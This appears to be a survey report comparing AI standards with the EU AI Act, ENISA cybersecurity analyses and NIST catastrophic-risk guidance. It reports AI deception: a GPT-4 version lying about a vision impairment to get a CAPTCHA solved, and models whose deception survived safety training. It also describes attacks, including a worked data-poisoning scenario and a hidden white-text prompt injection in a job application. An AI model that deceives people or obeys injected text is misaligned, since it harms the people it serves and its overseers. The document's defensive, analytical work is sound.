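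Golpayegani and Lewis later worked with Hernandez on the knowledge graph described earlier. Their paper called ISO/IEC 42001 and related standards strong candidates for adoption under the Act because they fit the existing system for certifying companies. In the same year, Golpayegani co-wrote *AI Cards*, which found ISO/IEC 42001 insufficient for Article 9. The two statements are compatible because auditors may know how to check compliance with a standard that lacks part of what the law requires.

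Pötsch relied on the JRC's 2023 analysis for the shortcomings of ISO/IEC 42001, so the two sources are not independent evidence. The paper's own four-step comparison tested the German catalogue against a framework from ENISA.

Dhiman worked from the published standard and the amended Act, but the mapping is coarse. For instance, it matches the Act's article on human oversight to "Annex A oversight controls" without naming any. *LAAF* does not list oversight as a subject, so a reader must guess which controls Dhiman meant. Dhiman acknowledges that nobody has yet validated the scheme in field studies.

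### The case for building on the standard

A company that needs an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate anyway, perhaps because its customers ask for one, would waste money by setting up separate procedures for the Act. Dhiman finds that the standard and the Act both cover the whole life of an AI system, organise the work around risk, and call for documentation, human oversight and attention to suppliers.

In Dhiman's example, a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants can evaluate the model for bias once, keep one set of decision logs and write one description of the model. It can then show the same files to a certification auditor and an authority. Hernandez and colleagues cite an estimate that demonstrating compliance with the Act costs €193,000 to €330,000, so even a modest saving would matter to a small company.

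Companies with a certified information security system should find ISO/IEC 42001 easier still, because they already have internal audits, document control and management reviews with the same structure. Pötsch expects extending that system to take minimal effort. That seems optimistic for a company that has never assessed how its products affect people, but the administrative part should be quick.

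ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, points out that providers of many high-risk systems are allowed to assess their own conformity. Without an outside assessor to find gaps, these providers depend heavily on their own documentation, testing and monitoring, and a management system can require staff to do this work regularly.

Pötsch proposes filling the standard's gaps with a national standard, BSI 200-5, which Germany's Federal Office for Information Security would publish. It would keep the structure of ISO/IEC 42001 and add the Act's requirements and more concrete technical controls. This could help German companies prepare for the Act, but it would not give them a presumption of conformity.

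These are good reasons to use the standard as a base, but they do not make a certificate evidence of compliance with the Act. Dhiman calls inferring compliance from a certificate a category error that could expose a company to liability.

### The case that the mismatch is conceptual

Nannini and colleagues argue that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation, whereas the quality management system required by the AI Act has to manage risk to people outside the organisation. They think that neither adding clauses to the standard nor linking its clauses to the Act's articles in an annex can resolve this difference.

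The hiring company from the previous section shows why extra clauses might not help. Suppose it adds a control on bias testing and discovers that its software rejects three quarters of the qualified applicants who have been ill. The rejections hardly affect the company's own objectives, and it still has no duty to put the applicants first, so it could record the finding, accept the risk and keep its certificate.

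An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor certifies a company's way of working, typically for three years with an annual check, whereas the Act applies to each high-risk system separately.

Defenders of the standard can answer that it does make companies consider people. Dhiman explains that the "AI system impact assessment" in Clause 8.4 concerns systems with a high potential impact on individuals, groups or society. ISO/IEC 42005, published in 2025, gives guidance on carrying it out. Nannini and colleagues themselves consider that guidance well suited to identifying the people affected by a single AI agent. They find it inadequate when one agent delegates work to others, because the assessment may miss people affected by those other agents.

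"Risk to the organisation" is therefore too simple a description of ISO/IEC 42001. But Article 9 requires companies to reduce harm, and a company can complete an impact assessment without reducing any. This makes the conceptual objection strong enough to rule out the standard as a substitute for EN 18286, but it is a much weaker argument against reusing the clauses on documents, roles or staff.

### An illustration: Article 17 scored three times

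Article 17(1) lists thirteen elements of a provider's quality management system. Dhiman's mapping covers the whole article in one cell, which refers to clauses 4 and 5 and to "governance controls" in Annex A. The table below separates the elements and scores the standard on each of them under three rules:

- Any mention: the standard deals with the subject somewhere.
- Compulsory: a requirement in clauses 4 to 10, which every certified company must meet, deals with the subject.
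- Fits the Act: the compulsory requirement would also serve the Act's objectives without a change of purpose.

This is only an illustration. It relies on Dhiman's mapping and on the titles of clauses and controls, so an analyst with the full text might change several scores.

| Element of Article 17(1) | Closest match in ISO/IEC 42001 | Any mention | Compulsory | Fits the Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
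| (a) Compliance strategy, including conformity assessment and changes to the system | Clauses 4 and 5, context and leadership | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (b) Design control and verification | Life cycle controls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (c) Development and quality control | Life cycle controls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (d) Testing before, during and after development | Life cycle controls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (e) Standards to apply, and other means where they fall short | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
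| (f) Data management | Data controls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (g) Risk management under Article 9 | Clauses 6.1 and 8.2 to 8.4, risk and impact assessment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (h) Monitoring after sale | Clause 9, performance evaluation | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (i) Reporting of serious incidents | Transparency controls | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (j) Communication with authorities, customers and others | Clause 7.4, communication | 1 | 1 | 1 |
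| (k) Record-keeping | Clause 7.5, documented information | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (l) Resources, including security of supply | Clause 7.1, resources | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (m) Responsibilities of managers and staff | Clause 5, leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 4 of 13 |

The standard covers 92% of the elements under the first rule, 54% under the second and 31% under the third. A company selling certification could advertise the first figure and a critic could quote the last, both without misquoting the standard.

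The four elements that pass every test are administrative. A procedure for filing documents or assigning responsibilities works much the same whether a company wants to protect job applicants or its own profits. Even for these elements, a score of 1 does not mean complete coverage, because a general clause on resources, for example, need not deal with security of supply.

The other three compulsory matches fail for different reasons. Clauses 4 and 5 require a company to consider its legal context and secure its managers' commitment, but they do not set out how to get a product through the Act's conformity assessment. Clause 9 mainly covers the management system's performance, while the Act requires the provider to collect data on how each product performs after sale. Risk management fails because the standard and the Act address risks to different parties. An analyst who considers the impact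 assessment in clause 8.4 sufficient would score risk management 1, which would raise the last total to five.

Treating the Annex A controls as compulsory has a larger effect, raising the second total from seven to 12. That assumption would be reasonable for a company whose Statement of Applicability includes all the relevant controls, but not for certified companies in general.

Two rows show how a match can go wrong. Dhiman matches incident reporting to clauses 9 and 10, in a row that also covers monitoring. Clause 10 requires a company to correct failures in its management system, not to report an injury to an authority, so the table does not count it as a match. A word search for element (e) would find a control on the specification of AI systems, but the Act uses "technical specifications" to mean the standards a provider chooses to apply.

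The 2021 study treated the thirteen elements as one sub-requirement, which helps explain the draft standard's perfect score on quality management.

### The causes of disagreement

Analysts have often compared different texts. The 2021 study and the 2022 comparison both used a draft of ISO/IEC 42001 and the proposed Act. Dhiman used the published standard and took account of the 2026 amendments. Nannini and colleagues compared ISO/IEC 42001 with both the Act and prEN 18286. This European draft is more detailed than Article 17, so comparing ISO/IEC 42001 with it can reveal more gaps.

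A mapping can hide gaps or multiply them depending on how finely it divides the legal text. ISO/IEC 42001 looks like a match for Article 17 of the AI Act when the whole article is one row, but an analyst who splits the article into thirteen rows finds at least one gap, even under the most generous rule for counting a match.

As the Article 17 table shows, the threshold for a match can change the result from nearly complete coverage to less than a third. Hernandez and colleagues address this by allowing partial matches, for instance where the law and the standard define a term differently. Many published mappings give only a clause number, so readers cannot tell whether the clause mentions a requirement in passing or sets out a full procedure for it.

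Disagreement about the object of risk is harder to settle, because two analysts can read the same clause in full and still differ. One marks Article 9 as covered because the company must assess its impact on people, while the other marks Article 9 as missing because they find no duty to reduce that impact. They should record both readings, because combining them as "partly covered" would hide a disagreement about the law.

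The author's interest affects what a mapping assesses. A certifier wants to know whether a company has a working management system that an auditor can check, while a regulator wants to know whether a product could harm someone.

Vendors also have a commercial reason to emphasise overlap. Modulos, which sells an AI compliance platform, claims in its *AI Governance Taxonomy* that a company moving on from ISO 42001 can reuse up to 50% of its controls. Even if that is true, the figure is little guide to how much of the law those controls cover. If half of the 38 controls, or 19, each met a different one of the 118 duties that Hernandez and colleagues found in part of the draft Act, they would cover 16% of those duties.

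Critics of ISO/IEC 42001 can have interests too. Those who have spent years writing a European standard have a reason to think Europe needed it. Meta supported the work of Hernandez and colleagues with a research gift, and large technology companies would benefit from one worldwide standard. These interests don't show that a particular match is wrong, but they suggest which matches to check first.

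### How to check a published mapping

A reader can do much of this without buying the standard.

1. Identify the texts. The mapping should give the edition of the standard and the version of the Act. If it refers to "users" where the Act now has "deployers", its author probably worked from the proposal.

2. Work out the direction. A mapping from the standard to the law shows how many clauses have a legal counterpart, while a mapping from the law to the standard shows how many duties have a matching clause. Only the second can reveal what is missing for compliance. The Art of Service's *EU AI Act vs ISO/IEC 42001:2023*, a vendor's mapping, rightly warns that the two directions give different results.

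3. Check the clause numbers against their titles. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a guide to an AI coding tool, includes a mapping that originally had wrong ISO/IEC 42001 clause numbers in seven rows. A review corrected them. It also compared the sources with their issuers' catalogues, but did not reassess whether the clauses matched the duties. A mapping that someone has "checked" may have had only its references checked.

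4. Pick one article and count its parts. The same handbook had listed only four of the five abilities that Article 14(4) requires for people who oversee a system. It had left out the ability to disregard or override the system's output, which is one of the most important. Anyone can find such an omission with the free text of the Act.

5. Ask what the reviewers rejected. The Art of Service reports that it examined 88 candidate matches and rejected none. If each had a 5% chance of being wrong and the reviewers caught every error, the probability of no rejections would be only about 1%. Either the candidates were unusually good or the reviewers were lenient.

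6. Read the matched clauses in full. This is where the reader needs the standard itself. Start with risk, data and monitoring, where a clause is most likely to have a different purpose from the law. Then add a random sample of the remaining matches. If 20 randomly chosen matches turn out to be correct, the error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. For each match, note whether the text is guidance, a control that the company may omit, or a compulsory requirement.

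7. Recalculate the total under a stricter rule. If coverage falls from 92% to 31%, as in the Article 17 example, report both figures along with the rules behind them. If the result hardly changes, the mapping is more trustworthy.

8. Look up the standard in the Official Journal. If it is cited there, compare the mapping with its Annex Z. ISO/IEC 42001 is not cited, so even a perfect mapping of it can only help a company plan the work.

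## ENISA's analyses of cybersecurity standards for AI

General management standards have received much more favourable assessments in cybersecurity than ISO/IEC 42001 received from the JRC. Bezombes, Brunessaux and Cadzow (2023) argue in *Cybersecurity of AI and Standardisation*, a report for ENISA, that standards written for ordinary software can already reduce many of the security risks of AI. Their main example is ISO/IEC 27001, which, like ISO/IEC 42001, is used to certify organisations rather than products. The report came out in March 2023, so it uses the Commission's proposal for the AI Act rather than the adopted text.

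### A narrow and a broad scope

In its narrow sense, the cybersecurity of AI means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI components, data and processes. Each of these goals faces attacks specific to AI:

- Confidentiality: an attacker sends a model many carefully chosen inputs and uses the answers to copy the model or find out whose data it learned from.
- Integrity: an attacker makes small changes to an input so that the model misreads it (evasion), or alters the training data or the model itself (poisoning).
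- Availability: an attacker submits an input designed to take so much computing time that the system stops serving anyone else.

The broad scope adds features that make AI trustworthy, including data quality, human oversight, robustness and traceability. Bezombes and colleagues include these features because they overlap with security. For example, a person who oversees a system for other reasons may be the first to notice an attack. The report does not cover how attackers or defenders use AI.

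The three authors concentrated on bodies whose standards can become harmonised standards: ISO and IEC, CEN and CENELEC, and ETSI. An inventory by StandICT listed more than 250 documents on AI across all organisations, but their contents were almost impossible to obtain, especially for drafts. Without the text, they could judge a document only by its title. Their evidence is therefore weaker than that of the JRC's IEEE study, whose reviewers read every document in full.

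The report's annexes mark with a cross which requirements of the Act each document relates to. They don't give clause numbers, and the report gives no scores. ISO/IEC 22989, a vocabulary standard, has a cross for all ten areas, while ETSI's security standard for consumer devices has one for risk management but none for cybersecurity. The annexes are useful as a reading list, but a cross doesn't show that a document covers a requirement.

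### The argument that AI is software

The central argument is that AI is essentially software, so general standards that already address threats to software can also protect AI if someone explains how to apply them. ISO/IEC 27001 and its companion ISO/IEC 27002 serve all three security goals (confidentiality, integrity and availability), while the quality management standard ISO 9001 helps with the last two.

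On this view, much of the gap is missing guidance. Bezombes and colleagues give the example of data poisoning, which software quality standards would treat as "data manipulation". An engineer who searches such a standard for "poisoning" will find nothing, even though it contains a measure that would help. The keyword search in the Commission's 2021 study could have missed such measures for the same reason.

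This argument has considerable merit. An attacker who can log in with a stolen password does not need a clever attack on the model, and according to the report, ordinary cyberattacks can do even more damage than AI-specific ones. Companies also know how to use ISO/IEC 27001, and a separate standard for every familiar threat would mostly duplicate existing ones.

The argument is weakest where the vulnerability comes from what a model has learned. A programmer can fix an error in ordinary software by correcting the faulty line, but a poisoned model's code may contain no errors. The report concedes that the opacity of some models can interfere with normal quality assurance.

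### The limits of the argument

Bezombes and colleagues list several other limits. An AI system can include hardware, infrastructure and organisational processes, which need their own guidance. ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO 9001 apply to organisations, but the right defences depend on the system and its use. They therefore recommend analysing each system separately and name ISO/IEC 15408-1 and ETSI TS 102 165-1 as helpful for this.

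Machine learning systems also make errors when nobody is attacking them, so users need to know how well a system normally performs. If the hiring tool from the earlier sections usually finds 85% of qualified applicants and suddenly finds only 60%, something has gone wrong, possibly because of an attack. According to the report, this check works better against large attacks than against targeted ones. In 2023 the standards for such metrics and tests were incomplete.

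Another gap concerns provenance, meaning where data and model components came from and what happened to them along the way. The report is inconsistent about this gap. Its analysis chapter describes the traceability of data and components as largely unaddressed, while its conclusions describe it as unaddressed "in practice" but covered well in drafts such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality. This leaves unclear whether standards committees need to write new clauses or companies need to start using the existing ones.

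Finally, some defences were not mature enough to standardise. Researchers were still working on defences against poisoning and adversarial examples, and their results were often impossible to compare because they tested under different conditions. Systems that keep learning after sale were particularly difficult, since someone would have to continuously check new data, reassess the risk and perhaps recertify the system.

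Committees cannot fix this last kind of gap by redrafting. Under the Commission's definition of the state of the art, it may not count as a gap. Bezombes and colleagues rightly say only that it "might" be one, depending on how conformity assessment works.

### The assessors and the recommendations

Under the broad scope, the main finding is a risk of duplication. Security and AI committees were both working on subjects such as robustness, and could end up with conflicting standards for the same feature. Improving one feature can also weaken another. For instance, publishing more about how a system works helps its users but can also help attackers.

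The report also found no standard that adequately covered cybersecurity and set out the skills that organisations need to audit, certify or test AI systems. An assessor who does not know how poisoning works could approve a vulnerable system, and bad assessments could distort the market.

The report makes eight recommendations based on these findings. It recommends that everyone use common terms, including a shared list of attacks. Standards bodies should write guidance on applying software security standards to AI, make their standards reflect the particular features of machine learning and the need for traceability, and connect their security and AI committees. To prepare for the Act, the report recommends analysing each system's risks (with sector standards where needed), funding research on immature defences, developing standards for assessors' tools and skills, and keeping the Act consistent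 with other cybersecurity laws.

*Mind the Gap in Standardisation of Cybersecurity for Artificial Intelligence*, ENISA's announcement of the report, adds that the agency was examining whether the EU needed a cybersecurity certification scheme for AI. Under the proposed Act, a system certified under such a scheme would have been presumed to conform to the cybersecurity requirement.

### A poisoned training set

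Suppose the provider of the hiring tool adds 10,000 career profiles from a public website to its 50,000 past applications. The profiles include 300 fakes that an attacker uploaded. Each fake lists an invented qualification, the "Delmar certificate", and describes a successful career. The fakes make up only 0.5% of the training data, but every record that lists the certificate describes a success, so the tool learns to recommend anyone who lists it. The attacker then sells the certificate to job seekers.

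The provider tests the tool on 10,000 applicants. None of them lists the certificate, so accuracy is still 89% and nobody notices.

ISO/IEC 27001 requires the company to assess its information security risks, choose controls and justify any it leaves out. A typical company would restrict access to the training data, log changes, vet suppliers and keep backups. The attacker gets past these controls without breaking in, because the company downloads the fake profiles itself. A checksum would not detect the poisoning, because it shows only whether a file has changed, and the company's copy matches the poisoned original.

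These controls would work much better against a departing employee who changes the outcomes of 300 past applications. Access limits might prevent the change, logs could reveal who made it, and a backup would restore the original data. The claim that AI is software fits this second case well but the first poorly.

The kind of quality checks ISO 9001 encourages might not solve the problem either. An inspector who reads 100 of the 10,000 profiles at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰) of seeing at least one fake. But each fake looks like an ordinary profile, so the inspector would probably pass it.

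ISO/IEC 27001 lets a company add its own controls to the usual ones. But the company has to know about an attack to add a control for it, which is a good reason for the guidance ENISA wanted.

Article 15(5) of the AI Act is more specific. It requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The proposal that ENISA worked from listed only "prevent and control", so lawmakers added the other three duties after the report. The table applies all five to the fake profiles. The measures in the middle column are examples, because the Act does not prescribe any.

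| Duty in Article 15(5) | What the provider could do | What typical ISO/IEC 27001 controls contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Verify a profile's claims before using it for training | Supplier checks, but no test of whether the content is misleading |
| Detect | Remove each qualification from test CVs, or add it, and see whether one item flips most verdicts | Logs of changes, which show nothing unusual here |
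| Respond | Suspend automatic recommendations and warn employers | An incident procedure, which works well here |
| Resolve | Delete the fake profiles and retrain the tool | Backups, if the company knows which copy is clean |
| Control | Have recruiters verify any qualification that strongly affects a score | Little |

The words "where appropriate" leave room for dispute, and Article 15(5) doesn't specify how well a measure has to work. A harmonised standard can resolve some of this uncertainty, but it cannot change the law. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the provisions themselves, for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models.

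### Securing the system when the model is vulnerable

Later in 2023, the Joint Research Centre published its own analysis of Article 15, *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*. The analysis emphasises that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the AI system as a whole. A model is an essential component, but it is not a system on its own.

This makes the immature defences less of an obstacle, because a provider does not have to prove that its model is immune to poisoning if other parts of the system keep the risk low. In the hiring example, ordinary software could check every qualification against an official register and delete those it cannot find before the application reaches the model. This would keep the Delmar certificate out of the model's input, although the model would still favour it.

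A provider has to assess the security risks of its own design to know whether such a measure is enough. The Joint Research Centre recommends combining established security practices with AI-specific controls, and repeating this work throughout the system's life. It also warns that some high-risk systems based on emerging technology may be unable to comply without new safeguards that have been shown to work. A tool that judges video interviews might be one of these, because there is no register to check a tone of voice against.

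Because the duty applies to the whole system, a provider also cannot blame its supplier. If the provider builds its tool on another company's poisoned model, the tool still has to withstand the attack. In a mapping, even an excellent standard on model robustness can therefore cover only part of Article 15(5), and an ordinary standard on access control may cover more of it than its title suggests.

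The two reports largely agree, but they are not entirely independent. The JRC and the Commission commented on ENISA's draft, and ENISA's table on trustworthiness adapts one from the JRC's 2021 mapping.

### The Cyber Resilience Act mapping

In April 2024 ENISA and the Joint Research Centre (JRC) published a mapping for another law, the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for hardware and software products. According to the JRC's *Cyber security standards*, the mapping identifies the most relevant existing standards for each of the law's requirements.

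The 2023 report mostly took the opposite approach, starting with the general standards and assessing how far they could protect AI. This is a sensible way to investigate a new technology but, as with ISO/IEC 42001, a poor way to find unmet duties. The 2024 mapping was also easier because most of the products are conventional and have much older security standards.

ETSI (2025), in *AI Act mapping and gap analysis to ETSI workplan*, goes through the Act article by article to find matching ETSI documents, then works in the other direction, listing ETSI's documents with the articles they support. ETSI describes the study's content as indicative and warns that it may have overlooked some standards.

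The Cyber Resilience Act mapping is relevant to AI because that law overlaps with the AI Act. If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, meeting that law's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. But the provider's declaration must still demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

The fake profiles show why that condition matters. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to protect data against unauthorised modification, but nobody modified the profiles after the company downloaded them. A standard could therefore cover this requirement fully and still fail to keep out the poisoned data.

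### What filled the gaps by late 2026

ISO/IEC 27090 comes closest to the guidance that Bezombes and colleagues recommended. It was at a preparatory stage in 2023 and was published on 14 October 2026 (ISO/IEC, 2026). It explains security threats specific to AI and how to detect and mitigate them. A security manager who reads it will know to list poisoned public data among the company's risks.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a commentary on the standard of that name, counts at least a dozen threats in the standard, with about a page of advice on each. It criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and insiders, such as departing employees, and for focusing on threats to the system's owner instead of those to users and third parties. The first omission is tolerable because companies can use ISO/IEC 27001 for insiders. The second is the familiar problem that the standard protects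 the wrong party. The standard also cannot give a presumption of conformity, because it is guidance.

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) requires developers who train on public data to document where the data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. The stated reason is that poisoned data will probably be discovered after training, if at all.

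In the hiring example, these records would help once someone exposed the fake profiles. If the attacker uploaded them in March and the provider had copied the site in February, the training data would not contain them. If the provider had copied the site later, the web addresses would show which profiles to delete. However, recording the exact source and date is only recommended ("should"), so a developer could comply with a much vaguer note such as "career profiles from public websites". The requirement would be far more useful if it made these details mandatory.

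techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the ETSI standard to a British code of practice and to guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies. It was not written for the AI Act, and EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), an entry in the Estonian standards catalogue, links it to no EU law. It therefore gives no presumption of conformity. The chair of the ETSI committee, whom UKAuthority's *ETSI publishes principles for cyber security of AI* names as Scott Cadzow, is presumably the S. Cadzow who co-wrote the ENISA report. That may help explain why the standard fits one of the report's gaps so well.

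JTC 21 is writing a separate standard for Article 15(5), CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. The draft went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It is meant to address the gap in metrics and tests with objective criteria for judging whether a measure is adequate. It also has sections on testing resistance to poisoning and on acceptance criteria.

The draft covers five kinds of attack, including data poisoning. For each attack, it has a subsection on each of the five duties in Article 15(5), for a total of 25. The draft is therefore broad enough, but an analyst still has to check whether each subsection gives a method that a provider can use and an assessor can verify.

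To deal with immature defences, the draft lets providers replace a technique that is not reasonably attainable with another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This is realistic, but it puts a heavy burden on the assessor, who has to recognise weak justifications.

The draft excludes conventional cybersecurity and has no normative references. A provider could follow all of it and still protect its training data with a weak password, so the provider also needs a standard such as ISO/IEC 27001. This combination of general standards for ordinary security and a special one for AI still reflects ENISA's argument.

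Progress on common terms is mixed. The European draft takes its definition of data poisoning from a draft of ISO/IEC 27090, as ENISA would have wanted. It also adds a note linking poisoning to "data manipulation", but the definition it cites comes from ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the size of software. That definition covers almost any processing of data, including sorting a list of names, so the note will not help anyone find the right security measure.

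Both new texts also cover prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. For instance, an applicant might write "recommend this candidate" in white text on a white page. In its 2023 report, ENISA did not list prompt injection in its table of attacks, but it predicted that new gaps would appear as the technology advanced. The European draft defines two forms of prompt injection but has only about a page on threats to generative AI, compared with about two on data poisoning.

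The gap concerning assessors has only partly closed. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets competence requirements for people who audit and certify AI management systems, according to ai-era.pages.dev's *ISO/IEC 42001*. iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* describes a 2024 European technical report on what assessors can examine, including data, designs and people. A technical report cannot require assessors to have particular skills.

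*ETSI launches new standard enabling continuous compliance for dynamic AI systems* (ETSI, 2026) announces a method that assessors can use for automated, ongoing conformity assessment. This addresses ENISA's concern about systems that keep learning, because a one-off audit provides little evidence about a model that retrains every week. The method still depends on choosing the right checks. If nobody tests whether a single qualification can change the hiring tool's recommendation, the tool could pass every week and keep recommending holders of the Delmar certificate.

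## Testing ISO/IEC and NIST risk standards against catastrophic risks

The analyses described so far mostly compared standards with legal duties. AI safety organisations more often start with a list of catastrophic risks, those that could cause very large and possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties. They ask whether a company could follow a standard faithfully and still release a model that causes such harm or helps someone else cause it. They focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at any given time.

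*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman et al., 2025) lists many catastrophic risks, including cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation of people, loss of control over an AI system, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Gaps are easier to report against a list of catastrophic risks than against a law, but harder to defend. A law has a fixed text, whereas anyone can add a risk to a list and so create a gap in every document that omits it. An analyst therefore has to justify each risk on the list and decide what counts as covering it. A document might name the risk, require the company to look for it, help the company set a limit, or specify what to do when a model exceeds that limit. Naming the risk is the least useful of these, because a company can mention biological weapons in a report and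 do nothing about them.

### What each document names and leaves open

| Document | What it names | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 31000 | No particular risks; any effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad | A cycle of identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating risks (guidance) | Which risks to look for and how much risk to accept |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | AI risk sources and affected parties, up to society at large | The same cycle, applied to AI (guidance) | How much risk to society to accept |
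| ISO/IEC 42001 | Objectives such as accountability, transparency and AI expertise | Assessment of risks and of impacts on people and society (requirements) | The limit, and whether to stop when an impact is severe |
| NIST framework | "Catastrophic risks" as a class | A safe halt to development and deployment until the organisation can manage such risks (voluntary) | What chance of a catastrophe is too high |
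| NIST generative AI profile | Weapons, cyberattacks and large-scale disinformation, but not loss of control | Test plans, release thresholds and a plan to halt (voluntary) | The thresholds, and the risks of more advanced systems |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001 mainly address narrow AI, which is built for one kind of task. For example, ISO/IEC 42001 has a company determine its role, such as producer, provider or customer. These roles blur with frontier models, because some companies both develop a model and sell it as a service, and their customers may retrain it for their own purposes. If a retrained model then helps someone make a weapon, each company can argue that the other was responsible for the risk.

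### NIST's profile for generative AI

A NIST "profile" applies the general framework to a particular technology or setting. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the profile for generative AI, names 12 risks. Weapons are listed first, and cyberattacks fall under information security. The entry closest to manipulation is "information integrity", which covers false and misleading content. It fits large volumes of fake news better than a chatbot that persuades individual users to do harmful things.

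The NIST profile omits loss of control because NIST limited it to risks with existing empirical evidence and left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems. This is a sensible rule for a government agency, but some relevant evidence already existed. Barrett and colleagues cite a test in which a pre-release version of GPT-4 got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots out, by claiming to have a vision impairment. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers made models deceptive and then could not remove the deception with standard safety training. Neither case involved a loss of control, but both make it less safe to assume that developers would notice and correct a problem.

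The profile does include some measures that would help with loss of control, such as protocols for deactivating a system. For weapons and cyberattacks, it suggests that companies plan regular tests before they develop a highly capable model, set minimum thresholds for release decisions and prepare to halt a project. It also suggests involving national security professionals and protecting whistleblowers. These are good suggestions, but each company has to decide for itself what the thresholds should be.

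The profile's evidence on weapons is also out of date. The profile cites research in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offers. That research tested models from 2024 or earlier, so developers can learn little from it about a model they are about to release.

### The case that a general process is enough

ISO 31000 can cover any risk. A developer worried about biological weapons can add them to its list of risks and take them through the standard's whole risk management process without needing a new clause. A standard that named particular catastrophes might even do harm, because companies could treat the list as complete and miss new dangers.

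NIST considered extreme risks from the start. In an early concept paper for its framework, it emphasised managing the aggregate risk from low-probability, high-consequence effects and mentioned the need to keep ever more powerful systems aligned.

Critics of these documents also build on them. Ziosi and colleagues organise their analysis of frontier AI around the stages of ISO 31000. Barrett and colleagues consider all areas of NIST's guidance at least partly applicable to general-purpose models, and they add no guidance of their own in some areas, such as defining a system's business value.

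Better implementation might also achieve as much as better standards. Ziosi and colleagues list ten open problems in planning risk management, the stage at which a company sets its scope, objectives and criteria. They classify five as shortcomings in implementation, which a new standard would not necessarily fix. They classify the other five, including how to tie the criteria for acceptable risk to actual harm, as conflicts with established risk management.

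Those criteria are the weak point in the case for a general process. A company can include biological weapons in its list of risks, follow every step and still conclude that other problems are more urgent.

### A rare catastrophe on a five-by-five matrix

The risk matrix in the hiring example had three levels each for likelihood and severity, but many companies use five. Suppose a developer multiplies the two ratings for these risks:

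| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model helps someone kill a million people | 1 (rare) | 5 (catastrophic) | 5 |
| The model gives customers wrong information about refunds | 3 (possible) | 2 (minor) | 6 |

The developer would deal with the refunds first. But if the yearly chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the expected toll is 1,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 100 deaths a year.

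The matrix fails because its numbers only rank outcomes and don't measure how much worse one is than another. If a wrong refund is rated 2 and a million deaths are rated 5, the deaths are far more than two and a half times as bad. The top level also has no upper limit. In Pouget and Zuhdi's example scale for product safety, the highest level covers everything from serious injury to death, so one death and a million deaths get the same rating.

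A scale in powers of ten would avoid this by adding exponents. A 1 in 10,000 chance (10⁻⁴) of a million deaths (10⁶) scores −4 + 6 = 2, or 100 expected deaths. A fault with a one-in-ten yearly chance of killing one person scores −1 + 0 = −1, or 0.1 expected deaths, so the catastrophe ranks higher, with a thousand times as many expected deaths.

ISO 31000 does not prescribe a risk matrix. It leaves the risk criteria to the organisation, and its companion IEC 31010 describes many other techniques. A company could use the same matrix and still require its board to review every risk of severity 5, whatever the score. The example therefore shows only that a company can follow ISO 31000 and rank the catastrophe second.

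Risk-bearing capacity, an alternative technique in IEC 31010, can lead a company to underestimate catastrophic harm. It is the amount of risk an organisation can take without endangering its stability or long-term goals. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing a million people, and a government values each life at €10 million in safety decisions. The catastrophe would cost €10 trillion, or an expected €1 billion a year. A company with assets of €1 billion cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only €100,000 a year. If it judges the risk by what it can bear, it will underestimate the harm by a factor of 10,000. The JRC found the same "wrong object" gap for job applicants, on a much smaller scale.

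Other industries don't leave such limits to the company. In US aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. The imagined catastrophe, which would kill a million people, is exactly at the 1 in 10,000 limit.

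The NIST framework comes closer to setting a limit, since it calls for a halt when "catastrophic risks are present". If any chance of a catastrophe counted, no company could develop a frontier model, so someone has to decide how large the chance must be. NIST says the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", which leaves that decision to the company.

### The Berkeley profile

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, started working on these gaps while NIST was still drafting its framework. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) offered guidance as a step towards standards on catastrophic risks. The group published a full profile for general-purpose models in 2023 and the revised version in January 2025.

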